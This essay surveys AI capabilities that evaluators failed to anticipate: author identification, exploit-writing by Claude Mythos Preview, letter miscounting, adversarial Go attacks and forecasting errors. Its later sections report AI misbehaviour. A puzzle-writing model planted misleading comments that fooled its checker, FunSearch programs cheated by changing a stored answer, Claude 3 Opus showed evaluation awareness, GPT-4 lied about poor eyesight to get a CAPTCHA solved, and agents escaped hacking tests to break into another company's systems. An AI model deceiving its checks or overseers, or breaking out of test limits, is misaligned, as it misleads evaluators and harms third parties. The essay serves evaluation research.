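GPT-3 was surprisingly better than GPT-2 at in-context learning. OpenAI had already seen a weak form of this ability in GPT-2 and planned tests of whether a larger model would be better at it, so it found the improvement before outsiders could use GPT-3. Those tests didn't cover programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that OpenAI found in an early investigation that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it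 to.

### Naming the author of unsigned text

Inferring who is writing can help a model predict the next word, so pre-training rewards this ability. But standard benchmarks didn't test whether a model could name an author.

The first evidence that a model could identify a text's author came from people using the GPT-4 base model to help them write. When the engineer Eric Drexler tried it, the model repeatedly named him as the author. A programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts that included her name. These stories are weak evidence, because nobody recorded how often the model was wrong or how many personal clues the drafts contained.

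In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes a more careful test from April 2026. She gave models 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series, and Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Piper had turned off the model's memory of earlier chats, and she got the same result on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's interface for programmers, so Claude wasn't reading her name from her account.

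Other writers soon repeated the test. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude recognised the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also recognised Tom Chivers from part of his 2019 book, though the book may have been in its training data. Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

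*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability on a much larger scale. One of the researchers had helped run ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. The models got one review at a time, with no internet access and no list of possible authors.

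| Model | Reviews with the right author named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

Guessing at random from the full list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. People who know the field would do better, but probably not as well as the best models. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that, under the same conditions, human researchers named the right author of a scientific text 11% of the time and language models 42%.

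The models use more than writing style to identify an author. For 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked for the author, it was right 76% of the time. Much of the ability is therefore knowing who works on what, which a well-read colleague also knows, but about a much smaller group of people.

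Familiarity with the writer matters most. The researchers gave models only each person's name and had them rate how well they knew that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. These ratings were a good guide to what the models could do, even though Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own habits were a poor guide to their behaviour. Opus 5.5's ratings of Reddit users were a better predictor of which accounts it would identify than the accounts' recent activity was.

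A test at low reasoning effort would have missed part of the ability. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had only limited knowledge of, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

Desai and colleagues also found that models had become good at telling human writing from AI writing, which earlier tests had shown they did badly. The researchers asked models whether a person or an AI had written the words in each of 860 documents, and which of them had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, and Fable 5.2 got both right 91% of the time. An evaluator who relied on the earlier tests would have badly underestimated this ability two years later.

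### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Mythos Preview's strength was in hacking, an ability Anthropic already tested its models for regularly. In March 2026, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. Without help, Opus 4.6 almost always failed to write an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw, for example to take control of a computer.

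A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported very different results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of a program ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

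Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's older benchmarks that they were no longer much use, so the researchers had it look for unknown flaws in real software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model couldn't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Outsiders can't check most of the other discoveries yet, because Anthropic is withholding the details until the software's maintainers fix the flaws.

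Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. But a model that gets better at understanding and repairing programs is also learning much of what it needs to attack them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three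 of ten attempts.

Both measures come from the same attempts, but the second makes progress look far more sudden, much as giving credit only for fully correct answers can make an ability seem to appear all at once. This effect may also explain part of the jump in working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for attacks and combine those blocks into complete attacks.

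Rapid progress did not surprise AISI, which had been making its tests harder since 2023. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every few months, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. AISI also tested a model on a simulated network with no active defenders, so it can't say whether that model could break into a well-defended one.

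### Miscounted letters

In 2024, many people shared screenshots of leading chatbots claiming that "strawberry" contains two *r*'s. This seemed absurd for models that did well on professional exams. The main cause is that models read tokens instead of letters. The word may reach a model as pieces such as "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model can count the letters only if it has learned how each piece is spelled.

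OpenAI had published evidence of this weakness four years earlier. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on scrambled-word puzzles, and none of its versions could reverse the letters of a word. The largest got fewer than 1% right. They explained that the model had to take apart tokens that each stood for a large part of a word.

A test had already revealed the problem, but users were judging the models by their other abilities. Exams for adults don't test letter counting, just as biology exams don't test whether students know that animals die. Models can often avoid miscounting by spelling the word out first, which puts the letters into separate tokens.

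### Go programs that lose to a weak player

By 2022, the best Go programs had been stronger than any person for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether that strength was reliable. They trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, by rewarding it for winning games against a fixed copy. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

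The new opponent was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

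These programs had learned by playing against themselves, so human data can't explain the weakness. A program's rating depends on its results against ordinary opponents, who rarely create such positions. A high average score can hide the same problem in any system, because the average may include very few of the situations in which the system fails.

Knowing about the weakness hasn't been enough to remove it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the trick, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of these attackers used variations of the same trick.

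### First-hand accounts from researchers

Researchers also find surprises while studying something else. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, several of which involve language models.

In one experiment, a model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of collecting puzzles that covered many combinations of skills. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments describing its simple programs as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. As a result, most of the collection's apparent variety was false. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model.

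FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and software scores the result. Researchers used it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. The models were simple and had little information about the problem, yet FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to one of the known limits. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, hadn't expected it to work so well. The same kind of search also produced programs that cheated, including one that found the stored correct answer and changed it.

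In the third case, Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents. It found the sentence, then remarked that someone might have inserted it as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention", an early sign of evaluation awareness. The remark wouldn't have affected the score, which measured only whether the model found the sentence, but Anthropic noticed it because a researcher read the answer.

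These accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing unexpected happened. The collection also mostly leaves out tests designed to look for a particular bad behaviour, so we can't use it to estimate how many surprises planned tests find. An earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues has the same limits. They chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection.

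The table brings the main cases together.

| Surprise | Earlier tests and expectations | Who found it, and how | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 learns tasks from examples in its prompt | GPT-2 did badly without fine-tuning | OpenAI, in planned tests | Before release |
| Models name the authors of unsigned text | No standard test | Users, then researchers in controlled studies | Not recorded for GPT-4; within weeks of release for Fable 5.2 |
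| Mythos Preview writes working exploits | Opus 4.6 nearly always failed | Anthropic, in planned tests | Before general release |
| Chatbots miscount letters | GPT-3 couldn't reverse words, but later models did well on exams | Users, in ordinary use | About four years after the GPT-3 tests |
| KataGo loses to a weak player | Ratings far above the best people | Researchers, by training an opponent to beat it | About three years after KataGo's first release |
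| A puzzle writer misleads the model that labels its work | The labels were meant to be an independent check | Researchers, while testing their system | During the experiment |
| FunSearch improves a mathematical record | The models knew little about the problem | Researchers, while testing their system | During the experiment |
| Claude 3 Opus remarks that it may be in a test | The test scored only whether it found a sentence | A researcher who read the answer | During internal testing |

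### Forecasts and results

Forecasts show what people expected before they knew the result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14%, but the best model scored 33%. The benchmark's designers keep adding problems, so the forecast and the score may be for different sets of problems, and the real error could be larger or smaller than 19 points.

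Forecasters have made the same kind of mistake before. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, experts gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave it 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at that standard in July 2025. Events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone doesn't show that the experts' forecast was bad.

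In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared one-year forecasts with results on four benchmarks. Forecasters had expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13%, but it was 50%. The only score they overestimated was for recognising images altered to fool the program, where they expected 70% and the result was 67%. The difference is small, but, like the Go results, it suggests that a system's resistance to deliberate attack may not keep up with its average ability.

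These forecasts were all about tests that already existed, so they are no guide to abilities that nobody had thought to test.

### What the record supports

Of the eight surprises in the table, three came from planned tests, two from users, and three from researchers who were doing something else. We can't turn these numbers into rates because the table lists well-known cases, not a random sample.

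The cases suggest that planned tests and ordinary use find different things. OpenAI and Anthropic found unexpectedly large improvements in abilities they were already measuring. Wang and colleagues found a failure nobody had described, but they were looking for a way to beat KataGo. People discovered author identification by noticing what a model wrote while they were using it for something else. None of the eight surprises came from a system that invents its own tests, such as Automated Capability Discovery, but such systems are too new to have had much chance to find any. Some surprises are discovered only when they cause harm. CSIS describes a case from 2026 in which AI agents escaped from tests of their hacking ability and broke into another company's systems.

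It is unclear whether evaluators have missed more strengths or more failures. Users can notice a failure like miscounted letters during ordinary use, but a strength may stay hidden until someone asks for it in the right way, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. This suggests that evaluators miss strengths for longer, though KataGo's weakness also stayed hidden for years because it appeared only in positions that ordinary opponents didn't create.

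Hindsight makes past surprises look easier to predict than they were. Now that we know models can identify authors, it seems obvious that training on next-word prediction would teach them to. The same argument might have convinced us that models would learn to factor large numbers. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this bias and ask them not to judge the original researchers too harshly for not predicting their results.

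Publicity also distorts the record. Piper set her test before Opus 4.7 passed it, which protects it from hindsight. But in a post quoted in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), she says she has several secret benchmarks and reveals them only when a model passes, so the public doesn't hear about the tests that models still fail. Models are also most likely to recognise writers with large audiences, whose reports spread furthest. If a thousand people try the test and the model recognises only the fifty best known, most of the reports that spread will be successes.

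Retelling can also exaggerate a surprise. In 2023, news reports said that GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and had pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers running the test had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and carried out the model's actions on the website. The model did come up with the excuse about its eyesight. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie, but much weaker evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme on its own.

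Evaluators could reduce these distortions by writing down what they expect before each test and publishing every result, including the unsurprising ones. They could then calculate how often results differ from expectations, and in which direction. These results would still cover only the abilities they had thought to test, so they would also need to record how users made their discoveries and which earlier tests had missed them.
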